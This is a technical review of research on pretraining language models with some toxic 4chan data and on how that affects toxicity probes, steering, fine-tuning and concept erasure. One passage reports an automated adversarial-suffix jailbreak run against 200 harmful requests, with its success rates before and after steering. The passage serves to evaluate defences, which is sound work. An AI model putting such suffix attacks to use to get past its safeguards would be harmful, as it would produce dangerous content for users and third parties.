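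The correlation can grow a great deal as toxic text becomes more common, even if the abuse itself stays the same. Suppose that half of all toxic passages mention a minority group, compared with 5% of other passages. If 0.1% of the corpus is toxic, the correlation between toxicity and such mentions is only 0.07, because so few passages are toxic. If 8% is toxic, the correlation is 0.44. Arranging its features to reflect the correlation would help a network little at 0.1% but might help it a lot at 8%.

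However, more data need not make correlated features overlap more. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the representations of the months became nearly perpendicular, while those of the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped. Frequent features may therefore separate despite their correlations, given enough dimensions. The 4chan data also contains non-toxic posts about minorities, and a model trained on both kinds of post predicts them better if it distinguishes between them.

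### Weighting overlap by co-occurrence

Entanglement, as Li and colleagues define it, counts an overlap in full even if the two features never occur together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes co-occurrence into account. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active with strength zᵢ, the effective interference between features i and j is

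Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × E[zᵢzⱼ] = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ,

where E denotes an average over the data. Here ρ is the cosine between the directions, π is how often both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. A positive value means that the two contributions reinforce each other, and a negative one that they partly cancel.

For example, suppose that a feature for slurs has a cosine of 0.5 with a chemistry feature and 0.1 with a feature for mentions of a minority. If slurs occur with chemistry in one token in 100,000 and with mentions of the minority in one in 1,000, the minority feature has 20 times as much effective interference as the chemistry feature at equal strengths. The entanglement of the slur feature would still be 0.5, which is its cosine with the chemistry feature.

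Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the eighth layer of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, about 40 of which were active at a time. During training, the total squared overlap between the features' directions rose, while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. In the most constrained autoencoders, the directions of features that were often active together moved closer to right angles, while the overlap between features that were rarely active together mostly stayed the same.

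Other autoencoders used separate vectors for detecting a feature and for writing it back into the activation. Features that often occurred together had overlapping writing vectors, but the vector for detecting one barely responded to the other. The first worked example has the same arrangement, with t as the writing vector and w as the detecting vector. This suggests that features in real language-model activations can also overlap considerably and still be easy to separate.

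The features in these experiments come from the autoencoder, and its design affects how much they overlap. Costa and Tolooshams therefore don't present effective interference as a measure of how a model's true concepts interact, or of whether the interaction is good or bad.

Effective interference would also be the wrong measure for some side effects of steering. Developers usually apply a steering vector to every text, including chemistry texts without slurs. If the vector overlaps with the chemistry feature, the damage depends on how common chemistry is, not on how often it occurs with slurs. Effective interference is better suited to measuring how features disturb each other in ordinary use.

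### What toxicity is correlated with

Much of the evidence on identity terms comes from systems that label or remove text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters and three chatbot safety classifiers on web sentences. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list used for C4 flagged 77% of those with transgender mentions and 49% of those with cisgender mentions. All three safety classifiers also flagged transgender mentions more often, at 1.5 to 1.8 times the rate for cisgender mentions. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender mentions (3.5% against 5.7%), because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people.

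These correlations depend heavily on who or what assigns the labels. C4's word list flagged 99% of mentions of Central Americans, while a classifier trained on the Jigsaw comments flagged 8%. In a sample of 500 sentences, two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged content. A probe trained on labels from one of these systems could therefore have an identity component that a probe trained on human judgements would lack.

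If the word list removes harmless pages about transgender people along with abusive ones, the C4-only model trains on fewer benign mentions of them, and the identity feature also becomes rare. Under premise 2, that feature should then overlap more with others, including toxicity. Adding 4chan data would supply more mentions of transgender people, but many would be hostile.

Dialect is similarly related to toxicity labels, since both Perspective API and C4's word list are biased against African American English. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020), a study of posts about the QAnon conspiracy theory, notes that Perspective also misses toxicity in misspelled words. Probes on ToxiGen would detect little overlap with dialect, because the dataset's statements are in fairly standard English.

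The evidence for topic is weaker. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, divided RealToxicityPrompts into three clusters by topic and had two chat models continue the prompts. Toxic continuations made up 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% of the clusters for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini. When they adjusted for topic, responsibility for toxic output was spread across more of the models' MLPs, so some of the apparent concentration came from topic. Three clusters are too coarse to capture most differences in topic, so the true correlation could be stronger.

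Topic and toxicity are probably linked much more closely in the 4chan data, since it all comes from one politics board. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) describes many of the board's users as alt-right supporters. To measure the link, researchers could use the labels that Papasavva and colleagues published to compute how much more often toxic posts mention a given group than other posts do, and compare the result with C4.

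In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) measured the overlap between harm and language features inside models. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that predict a harmful answer and features that predict the language of the prompt. For each of the top five harm features, they took the highest cosine similarity with any of the top five language features, then averaged these values. Over the late layers and eight languages, the average was 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B. Random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.02. In the late layers of Gemma-2-9B, the values were lower, at around 0.1.

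These overlaps affected what happened when Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the harm features for Hindi prompts. Llama and Qwen, where the cosine was above 0.5, often stopped answering in Hindi, while Gemma, where it was 0.04, mostly continued. Harm here means giving dangerous help, which is not the same as toxicity, and three models are too few to establish why the overlap differs. Still, the study shows that researchers can measure overlap in full-sized models without knowing every feature.

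Some of toxicity's correlations with other concepts come from its meaning. A text cannot demean a religious group without referring to it in some way. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) points out that researchers cannot disentangle the representations of concepts that are themselves entangled. So the lowest achievable overlap between the representations of toxicity and group identity may be well above zero, whatever the training data.

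### A direct test in Olmo-1B

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) notes that most probing studies report accuracy and discard the probes' weights, which contain information about how concepts relate. Researchers could test premise 3 by comparing probe accuracy with the overlaps that would test premise 2, using the same activations from all twelve models.

This would need texts in which toxicity varies independently of benign features such as mentions of a religion. ToxiGen partly meets this need, but it lacks comparable statements that don't mention a group. Researchers could write matched pairs, such as a hostile and a neutral version of the same remark. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the difference of means over such pairs cancels whatever the two versions share. Pairs that differ only in a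 benign feature would give the direction for that feature.

Raw probe weights would be a poor substitute. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that the weights of probes fitted by unregularized least squares concentrate on directions where activations hardly vary and that have no reliable effect on the output. Cosine similarities between such weights could reflect sampling noise more than any property of the model.

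Noise can also mislead in the difference of means, because it makes the measured cosine smaller than the true one. Suppose the true cosine between toxicity and religion is 0.3 in every model. If the clean model has a weak toxicity signal, two estimates of its toxicity direction from separate halves of the texts might have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other, compared with 0.81 in a model trained on 4chan data. If the two estimates for religion have a cosine of 0.9 in both models, the measured overlap between toxicity and religion would be 0.14 in the clean model and 0.26 in the 4chan model. Entanglement would appear higher in the 4chan model only because its toxicity direction was estimated more precisely. Dividing each measured cosine by the square root of the product of the two split-half cosines gives 0.3 in both models.

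Each attention head would then have a probe accuracy and a set of corrected overlaps. If premise 3 is right, the heads whose probes improve most with 4chan data should also be those where toxicity's overlaps shrink most. The same pattern should hold across the twelve training runs. The test would also need a control, such as the overlap between past tense and mentions of food, which should not change much. If that overlap shrank too, 4chan data or longer training would have spread features out in general.

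Researchers could also split the gain in d′ into its sources. For each head, they would measure the distance between the toxic and non-toxic means, the noise, and how much of the distance a probe loses by canceling the benign features. If that loss shrank as the 4chan share rose, Li and colleagues' explanation would be right. If the distance grew while the overlaps stayed the same, 4chan data would have made toxicity easier to detect without making it less entangled.

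## What entanglement predicts for steering, and what steering experiments found

For a developer who wants a polite model, separable toxicity is useful mainly if it is also easier to suppress. Premise 4 is that when toxicity overlaps less with other features, steering can reduce it by a given amount with less damage to everything else the model does. Li and colleagues found that adding some 4chan data to training made their models much easier to steer. But at equal steering strength, the model trained on 4chan data suffered more damage than the one trained on clean data, and their results provide little evidence that reduced overlap was what made steering easier.

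### How a push along one direction shifts other readings

Let v be the toxicity direction and vⱼ the direction of a benign feature j, both of length 1. If a later layer reads feature j along vⱼ, it gets vⱼ · h from the activation h. Steering adds a push of size a along v, so the reading becomes

vⱼ · (h + av) = vⱼ · h + a(v · vⱼ).

The last term is the side effect. With a push of 5, it is 4 if the cosine is 0.8, roughly the average entanglement in Li and colleagues' toy transformer, and 2.15 if the cosine is 0.43, the lower bound they calculated. In a language model with 1,024 dimensions, the closest pairs among 50,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of 0.14, and the side effect would be only 0.7.

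The same push shifts the toxicity reading by a, so the cosine is the side effect per unit of intended effect. Premise 4 follows directly for the feature that overlaps most with toxicity. Total damage also depends on the smaller overlaps. For example, the squared shifts of a thousand features with a cosine of 0.03 add up to more than the squared shift of one feature with a cosine of 0.8.

The derivation assumes that later layers read each benign feature along that feature's own direction, but they may not. In the earlier two-dimensional example, toxicity adds (1, 0) to the activation and a mention of a religion adds (0.8, 0.6). A layer could read religion from the second coordinate alone. A push along (1, 0) would then leave the religion reading unchanged, even though the two directions have a cosine of 0.8. A push along the toxicity probe's normal, (0.6, −0.8), would shift the reading by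 0.8 per unit. The damage therefore depends on how later layers read the activation and on which "toxicity direction" the developer uses.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a more general version. Let φⱼ(h) be the strength of feature j at a later layer, as a function of the earlier activation h. For a small push,

change in φⱼ ≈ a ∇φⱼ(h) · v.

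The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) is the direction to which the later feature is most sensitive. It replaces vⱼ and can differ between texts.

Duan also tested whether overlap predicts side effects. For 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction to the activation and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. In GPT-2-small, features with a higher average absolute cosine with their nearest neighbours tended to change more of the later features (a rank correlation of 0.47). In Pythia-70M, geometry alone barely predicted this count. The best single predictor there, and in Llama-3.1-8B, was the size of the feature's direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens. Overlap therefore seems to matter in some models, but it does not predict side effects reliably enough to replace measuring them directly.

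Some side effects may also be hard to avoid. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that features often overlap because their meanings are related, and that forcing them to be perpendicular could distort the concepts. If toxicity overlaps with mentions of minorities for this reason, a vector with that overlap removed might represent toxicity less well. Shi and colleagues also report that steering can damage behaviour that researchers want to keep, even after they have successfully located the concept.

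### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues steered their models with inference-time intervention, a method that Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed to make models more truthful. For toxicity it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on each attention head, as in the probe experiments, rank the heads by held-out accuracy, and keep the best K.
2. For each of these heads, choose a unit vector θ that points away from toxicity, and measure the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it.
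3. While the model generates text, add ασθ to the head's output at every token, where α is the steering strength.

For each selected head, the intervention adds the vector αQσθ to the residual stream, where Q is the matrix that carries the head's output into the stream. This vector is the same for every token, so a developer can store it in the model's weights as a constant, and the steered model will run as fast as the original.

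The factor σ makes steering strengths comparable between heads. If activations along θ have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one head and 2 in another, a push of 1 would be huge for the first and small for the second. With the scaling, α = 4 shifts each head's activations by four of their own standard deviations.

In the original experiments, Li, Patel and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored the model by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, since a model could be perfectly truthful by always declining to comment. This score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% when θ was the difference of means, but only to 34.8% when θ was the probe's normal. The probe's normal was better for classifying but worse for steering, as in the truthfulness experiments of Marks and Tegmark and of Sadeghi and Becker.

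The choice of heads also mattered. When Li, Patel and colleagues steered every head, the best score was 35.4%. A model with a few heads that have very high probe accuracy may therefore be easier to steer than one with many mediocre heads, which is why the fatter tail in the Olmo probe accuracies matters.

### Steering results for the Olmo models

Li and colleagues steered 30 heads in each Olmo model, at strengths of 4, 8 and 12. The models continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API scored the continuations. Li and colleagues measured damage to the models by computing cross-entropy loss, the average prediction error, on ordinary web text.

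Without steering, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose from 0 to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10% and then rose, but stayed below that of the steered clean model. The full results for the clean and 10% models are below, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Steering strength | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
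| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | 4 | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | 8 | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | 12 | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | 4 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | 8 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | 12 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The 10% model started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic at every steering strength. At full strength, steering removed 95% of the 10% model's toxicity on ToxiGen, compared with 52% of the clean model's.

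A developer would care more about how toxic the models are at the same loss. The 10% model at medium strength has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 at full strength. At these settings, the 10% model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

With weaker steering, the 10% model is less toxic than the clean model at the same loss on both datasets. At strength 4, the 10% model has a loss of 2.65 and toxicity scores of 16.25 on ToxiGen and 20.09 on RealToxicityPrompts. Interpolating between the clean model's results gives scores of about 34.5 and 23.8 at that loss. The 10% model's advantage on RealToxicityPrompts is therefore about four points at a loss of 2.65, and it disappears by a loss of 2.85.

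The difference between the datasets has at least two possible explanations. Li and colleagues trained their head probes on ToxiGen. If they also took the steering directions from those probes, ToxiGen tests steering on the kind of text used to find the directions, while RealToxicityPrompts tests whether the directions transfer to other text. The 4chan posts also share ToxiGen's subject matter, so a direction that the 10% model learned from hostile posts about minorities could work very well on ToxiGen but only moderately well on general swearing.

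The results for the 10% model probably overstate its advantage slightly, because Li and colleagues picked it for having the lowest steered toxicity. With two training runs per mix, some of its lead over the neighbouring mixes could be luck, but luck can't explain a gap as large as the one on ToxiGen.

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two methods that label the pretraining text by its toxicity and then ask the model for non-toxic text. The method that did better on ToxiGen scored 18.99 on that benchmark and 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.73. The 10% model with the weakest steering did better on all three measures.

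### More damage at equal strength

Full steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10% model and 0.28 in the clean one. This means the geometric average of the probability given to the correct next token fell by about 46% and 24%, respectively. If toxicity overlaps less with other features in the 10% model, the simple derivation predicts that steering of the same strength would damage that model less.

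The scaling by σ may explain this. If activations in the 10% model vary more along the toxicity direction, the same α shifts them further. Li and colleagues don't report σ, but the losses give a rough idea of how much it would have to differ between the models.

In the clean model, the loss rose by 0.03, 0.12 and 0.28 at steering strengths of 4, 8 and 12, almost exactly in proportion to the square of the strength. This makes sense if training has left the average activation close to its best value. A small shift in either direction would then barely raise the loss, and the increase would grow with the square of the shift.

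If loss also rose with the square of the push's length in the 10% model, a push about 1.5 times as long would explain that model's extra loss at full strength. Its loss increases of 0.03, 0.23 and 0.61 fit this rule less well, but the increase at medium strength implies a similar factor of 1.4.

A stronger toxicity signal could explain only part of this. The spread σ combines the variation within each class with the distance between the classes. For a head with a d′ of 2, σ is 1.41 times the within-class spread. Raising d′ to 3 would raise the probe's accuracy from 84% to 93%, but σ would grow by only 27%, to 1.80 times the within-class spread. For σ to be 50% larger, activations would probably also have to vary more among texts of the same class.

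If the spread really is 1.5 times as large, the medium push in the 10% model is as long as the full push in the clean model, so the comparison at equal loss is also a comparison at equal length. The damage is similar (0.23 against 0.28), but toxicity on ToxiGen falls by 41 points instead of 22. On this reading, 4chan data roughly doubled the effect of steering on toxicity and did little to reduce the damage, whereas premise 4 predicts a similar effect with less damage.

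The 10% model's later layers may also respond more strongly to the toxicity direction. In LLaMA-7B, Li, Patel and colleagues found that pushing heads at a strength of 20 raised the loss by 0.25 along the difference of means for truthfulness, compared with 0.03 along random directions. Some of that gap could come from a larger σ along the difference of means. But a direction that strongly affects the output will also tend to change predictions on unrelated text, even if it overlaps little with any other feature.

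Part of the increase in loss is also an intended effect of steering. Ordinary web text contains some insults and angry comments, and a model steered to be polite will predict them badly. The 10% model presumably predicted them better before steering, so its loss on them could rise more.

It would help to steer both models with vectors of equal length and plot toxicity against loss. A direct test of premise 4 would also measure the effect on particular benign features. Researchers could compute loss separately on texts about religion, sexual orientation and chemistry, and check whether it rises most on the texts whose features overlap most with toxicity. If adding 4chan data reduced the extra loss on those texts, overlap would be a good explanation. Average loss over all web text can't distinguish the effect of overlap from a general drop in fluency.

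### Why steering worked less well beyond 10%

Li and colleagues conclude that steerability can decline if a model is trained on too much toxic text. They did not test whether separability kept improving beyond 10% toxic text. If it did, something else must explain the rise in toxicity after steering.

The simplest possibility is that steerability did not decline. Steered toxicity is unsteered toxicity minus the reduction from steering. Suppose steering removes 40 points from a model that starts at 50, and 43 points from one that starts at 58. The second model is more steerable but ends up more toxic, at 15 instead of 10. Since unsteered toxicity kept rising up to the 20% mix, this could explain some of the upturn in steered toxicity.

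The fixed number of heads may also matter. If more heads carry information about toxicity in the 25% model, as its probes suggest, then steering 30 leaves more of them unsteered, and these can still contribute to toxic output. Steering 60 heads in the 20% and 25% models would be an easy way to test this.

Overlap between toxicity and mentions of minorities could also have grown as the two became more correlated in the data. The side effects of steering would then get worse even as probes improved. This would leave premise 4 intact but undermine premise 3's use of probe accuracy to measure entanglement.

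### The benefit for prompting and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also tried methods that don't push activations along a fixed direction. One was to instruct the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. This reduced the clean model's toxicity from 41.40 to 32.12 on ToxiGen and had almost no effect on RealToxicityPrompts. In the 10% model, it reduced toxicity from 49.50 to 29.07 on ToxiGen and from 46.08 to 24.84 on RealToxicityPrompts, without raising the loss.

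An instruction may work better because a model trained on a lot of abuse can better identify what the instruction rules out. This fits the finding that the models trained on more 4chan data were better at answering whether a statement was toxic. Overlap between directions is a less natural explanation, because it's not obvious how it would make an instruction work better.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses, also benefited. After DPO, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.67 in the clean model and 13.02 in the 10% model, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. In the 10% model, DPO produced lower toxicity than medium steering, at a lower loss. Steering did much better on ToxiGen, where toxicity after DPO was 27.45. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, improved by about two points on each dataset.

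For both kinds of fine-tuning, toxicity was lowest with 10% or 15% 4chan data and slightly higher at 20%. The rise at 20% is therefore unlikely to come only from a feature of inference-time intervention, such as the fixed number of heads. Less entanglement might also help DPO if DPO works by shifting activations away from the regions that trigger toxic text, as Lee and colleagues' work on GPT-2 suggests. But a general improvement in how the model represents toxicity would explain the prompting and DPO results at least as well.

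Evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Li and colleagues tested 200 harmful requests with an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to each request. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both unsteered models. With full steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model. The 7.5-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors at this sample size, and the 10% model's higher loss could mean that it was worse at writing anything coherent, including harmful answers.

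### Separability as a predictor of steerability

Other researchers have compared many concepts within the same models to find out which are easiest to steer. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety, one of which is about recognizing insults and threats. They tested six chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each dataset and layer, they used the difference of means as the steering vector and measured separability with a signal-to-noise ratio:

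SNR = |Δμ|² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋).

The ratio is the squared distance between the two class means divided by the variance within the two classes, summed over all dimensions. Steerability here means how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer grows as the multiplier on the steering vector increases.

The two measures correlated at 0.76 across all models, and between 0.69 and 0.82 within each model. The correlation was still 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset or for the layer. Part of the correlation may arise because a longer Δμ both raises the SNR and moves the activation further for the same multiplier. But on the personality datasets, the SNR was a better predictor than |Δμ|² alone in five of the six models.

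To find out why separability predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known feature direction v₀ and many other features as noise. They varied how strongly the features could overlap, how many were active at once, and how far apart the two classes were along v₀. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) had a correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the difference of means and v₀, and −0.01 with the largest overlap allowed between features.

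This is evidence against premise 3 and suggests a different link between separability and steerability. Any estimated direction includes some sampling error. If the true difference between the classes and a perpendicular error both have length 1, the estimate has a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. If the true difference doubles in length and the error stays the same, the cosine rises to 0.89. A stronger signal therefore improves both separation and the accuracy of the steering vector, without changing how much features overlap. If 4chan data strengthened the toxicity signal, this could explain why steering became so much more effective without becoming gentler.

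However, the artificial experiment doesn't rule out an effect of overlap. The maximum overlap allowed between any two features ranged only from 0.04 to 0.24, and the pair that overlapped most may not have included v₀. The other features were also equally common in both classes, so their effects on the difference of means tended to cancel. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not measure side effects in that experiment or test whether better separation reduced damage to fluency in the real models. Their results support only half of premise 4, the link between separability and the effect of steering on its target.

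*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about assistant behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the two classes had a higher d′ along the difference of means. It also worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. If insults, threats and stereotypes each shift activations in a different direction, their average may be a poor steering vector for all of them.

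Braun also made steering vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so there may be no single correct direction whose overlap with other directions determines the side effects. Braun's datasets and Bhattarai and Alhanai's personality datasets come from the same collection, so the agreement between the two studies is less independent than it looks.

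### When separation does not predict steering

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found no relationship between separation and steering success (correlation −0.045). They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to imitating Marie Curie, and used GPT-4.1 to grade its free-form answers.

This conflicts less with the other results than it seems. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as the average difference between activations and in another as the difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples. Neither description includes the spread within each set, so a behaviour could have a large difference and still be poorly separable. They also found that using more examples made the activation difference smaller but improved steering, which makes sense if more examples average out the noise and give a more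 accurate direction.

In their grades for free-form text, the target trait first became stronger and then faded as the steering strength rose, while the answers became steadily less coherent and relevant. Multiple-choice tests can miss this decline. Average coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Strong steering could similarly lower a toxicity score by making the text too incoherent to be insulting. This may partly explain the 10% Olmo model's score of 2.63 on ToxiGen, at a loss of 3.23.

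Steering can fail at a layer even when a probe separates the classes almost perfectly there. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B that were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers did not change the model's answer.

Billa found a better predictor by applying the model's unembedding matrix to the activations of intermediate layers and checking how often the highest-scoring token was the right answer. This shows whether a layer represents the concept in a form the output layer can use. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the best layer's score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the probability of an answer by 77 percentage points for continents, but typically by less than one point for odd and even numbers.

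Steering a concept more closely aligned with the output also tended to do less damage relative to its intended effect. For each concept, Billa divided the effect on the intended answer by the change in predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. This ratio had a rank correlation of about 0.64 with output alignment in three models. The prediction from output alignment did not use overlap with other features.

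Billa's result is relevant to how inference-time intervention chooses heads, although the tasks have one-token answers and toxicity depends on whole passages. A toxicity probe may work very well on a head because the head detects swearwords in the input, even if the head has little influence on what the model writes. 4chan data could have helped steering by giving the heads with the most accurate probes more influence on the output. The lists of words nearest the toxicity direction in the Olmo models are weak evidence for this explanation.

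### Steerability during training

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, at many points in its training. They lightly fine-tuned each saved version to hold a conversation, added a direction for an emotion, and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in the output. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could already write angry text before then when prompted.

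Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which were still only weakly steerable at the end. Steerability emerged at roughly the same time as linear separability grew. She and colleagues used the same steering strength at every stage, so changes in the size of the activations could explain some of this pattern.

These results raise the possibility that the clean Olmo model only needed more training. After such short training, toxicity may have become steerable in the 10% model but not yet fully in the clean one. Researchers could test this by steering both models at several points in a much longer training run and checking whether the gap closes.

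### Control over a subject that developers filtered out

Premise 4 rests on the broader claim that developers can control a model's behavior on a subject only if the model knows something about it. Rathi and Radford tested this claim with the models they had trained on data with medical text filtered out. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter chat versions to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

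The model trained with medical tokens filtered out refused the new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused the ordinary requests. It had learned the rule better despite knowing far less medicine. So developers can control a model's behaviour on a subject it has barely seen, at least when they want it to refuse.

Rathi and Radford again credit the unfamiliarity of medical words, a cue that toxic text mostly lacks. The desired behaviour also differs. Developers wanted the medical model to refuse every health question, but a detoxified model has to keep writing about minorities without demeaning them, and word unfamiliarity doesn't help with that.

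The filtering method also made a large difference. When Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents instead of individual tokens, the model learned the rule badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. C4's word list also removes whole documents, so this result is the closer parallel to the clean Olmo model. It suggests that filtering toxic text token by token might leave a model easier to control than C4's filter does, although it would probably miss stereotypes that contain no offensive words.

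## What entanglement predicts for erasing toxicity, and what erasure experiments found

Premise 4 also covers concept erasure. Steering adds the same vector to the representation of every text, while erasure changes each representation by a different amount, so that a linear classifier can no longer tell toxic texts from others. By Li and colleagues' reasoning, erasure should do less damage in a model trained on more toxic text, but they did not test this.

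The mathematics only partly supports this. Erasing toxicity does more damage to the model when toxicity overlaps with other features, but erasing a more separable concept does not always do less damage. Experiments on ordinary models have removed up to about half of their toxic output with modest damage. None compared models pretrained on different amounts of toxic text.

### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses an exact definition of successful erasure, which is that the activations linearly guard the concept. This means that, for every convex loss function, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. If 10% of texts are toxic, the best constant guess under cross-entropy loss is to give every text a 10% probability of being toxic, and no linear probe on linearly guarded activations does better.

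Belrose and colleagues prove that activations linearly guard toxicity, meaning that no linear probe can predict it with lower average loss than the best constant guess, exactly when the average toxic activation equals the average non-toxic one. For a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by the average of its class (Jensen's inequality). If the two averages are equal, this replacement makes the probe's output constant, so the probe can't beat the best constant guess. If they differ, a probe can beat it by adding a small weight along the difference.

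This guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier irony example, the toxic texts were (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the benign ones were (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both classes average (0.5, 0.5), so toxicity is linearly guarded even before any edit. A small neural network could still classify all four texts correctly, and so could the later layers of a language model.

### The smallest edit that equalizes the averages

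Many edits would make the averages equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine edit, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For a yes/no concept it takes a simple form. Let Δ be the difference of means, μ the average of all activations and Σ their total covariance. The edited activation is

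x − Δ (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

Substituting the toxic average and the non-toxic average for x gives the same result, so the edit does equalize them.

The fraction is a toxicity score, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of Δ, the difference of means. The score uses the direction Σ⁻¹Δ, which is parallel to the normal of an ideal probe, Σ_w⁻¹Δ, where Σ_w is the within-class covariance.

Most toxicity experiments have instead used orthogonal projection, which measures and removes toxicity along the same direction. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that projecting out the difference of means is a special case of LEACE in which activations have mean zero and identity covariance, conditions that real activations rarely meet.

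The difference between orthogonal projection and LEACE matters when features overlap. In the earlier two-dimensional example, toxicity adds (1, 0) and a mention of a religion adds (0.8, 0.6), independently of each other. Orthogonal projection deletes the first coordinate and reduces the religion vector to (0, 0.6). LEACE measures toxicity along (0.6, −0.8), which is perpendicular to the religion vector, so it removes toxicity and leaves religion intact. If each feature is present in half the texts and activations also vary randomly by 0.2 in every direction, LEACE changes the religion vector to about (0.55, 0.6), which is still much less damage than the projection does.

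Belrose and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in language models when they erased part of speech from the input to every layer. LEACE raised LLaMA-7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A similar method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions had no visible effect. Part of speech is far more important than toxicity for predicting text, so these results don't show how much erasing toxicity would raise the loss.

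### What erasure costs

The average squared change under LEACE is the average of the squared score times |Δ|². Since the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ is Σ, this comes to

cost = |Δ|² / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

To connect the cost with separability, let p be the toxic share of the texts and let m = ΔᵀΣ_w⁻¹Δ. This m is the square of d′ for the best linear probe. The total covariance is the within-class part plus the part due to the gap between the classes:

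Σ = Σ_w + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ.

Multiplying Σ by Σ_w⁻¹Δ gives (1 + p(1 − p)m)Δ. Therefore ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = m / (1 + p(1 − p)m), and

cost = |Δ|² (1/m + p(1 − p)).

With |Δ| = 1 and equally large classes, the minimum mean squared change needed for erasure is 0.50 at m = 4, where the best probe is about 84% accurate, and 0.31 at m = 16, where it is about 98% accurate. It cannot fall below 0.25, however separable the classes become, because every eraser has to bring the two class averages together.

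This supports premise 4 as long as |Δ| stays fixed. If m instead rises from 4 to 16 because the toxicity signal doubles in length while the within-class variation stays the same, the total change from erasure is 4 × (1/16 + 1/4) = 1.25, two and a half times the original 0.50. Probes are just as accurate as in the case where the total fell to 0.31. Most of the increase comes from removing the larger difference between the classes, which is the purpose of the edit. The rest of the total, |Δ|²/m, is the collateral change, which stays at 0.25 even though the probes become more accurate.

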